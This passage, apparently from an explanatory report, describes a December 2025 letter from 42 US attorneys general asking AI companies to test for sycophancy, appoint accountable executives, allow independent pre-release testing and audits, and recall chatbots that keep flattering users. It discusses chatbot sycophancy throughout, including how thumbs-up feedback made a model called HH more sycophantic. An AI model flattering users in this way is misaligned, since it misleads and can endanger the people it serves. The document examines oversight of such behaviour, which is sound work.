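In December 2025, 42 attorneys general of US states and territories wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, about "sycophantic and delusional" chatbots. They wanted commitments by 16 January 2026, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025).

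Many of their requests concern how a company decides to release a model. In the letter, the Attorneys General (2025) asked the companies to:

- test models for harmful sycophancy before release, and publish the results before the rollout;
- name executives responsible for sycophancy and for product releases;
- judge staff and leaders partly on safety, and not just on revenue or the number of users;
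- keep decisions about safety separate from efforts to increase revenue;
- let independent outsiders test models before release and publish what they find without the company's approval;
- protect employees and contractors who raise concerns about sycophancy.

They also asked for independent audits that state and federal regulators could review, and for a procedure to recall a chatbot if its maker can't stop dangerous flattery.

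None of these requests is binding, because a joint letter from attorneys general has no legal force, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* explains. But the companies must obey state laws against defective products, deceptive practices and failure to warn users of risks, and the attorneys general warned that widespread flattery might violate those laws. A state would have to prove a violation in court, probably long after the launch. Even so, the risk of an expensive lawsuit gives a company's leaders a stronger reason to delay a release when testers object.

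The letter also shows why a company might regret being candid. The attorneys general cited OpenAI's own account of HH to explain how thumbs-up data can make a model more sycophantic.

Some of the requests closely follow proposals that Georgetown Law (2025) had published in November. The proposals also asked companies to publicise the approval process required for each release. Georgetown Law thought companies were unlikely to adopt such measures voluntarily, because doing so could conflict with how they make money.

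The attorneys general left the proposal about approval processes out of their letter, although it would reveal the most about a vibe check. They also didn't ask companies to disclose testers' objections or give testers a veto. An auditor who received only HH's test scores would have seen the same good results that persuaded OpenAI to release it. To learn of experienced testers' doubts, the auditor would also have needed their objections and the company's reasons for overruling them.
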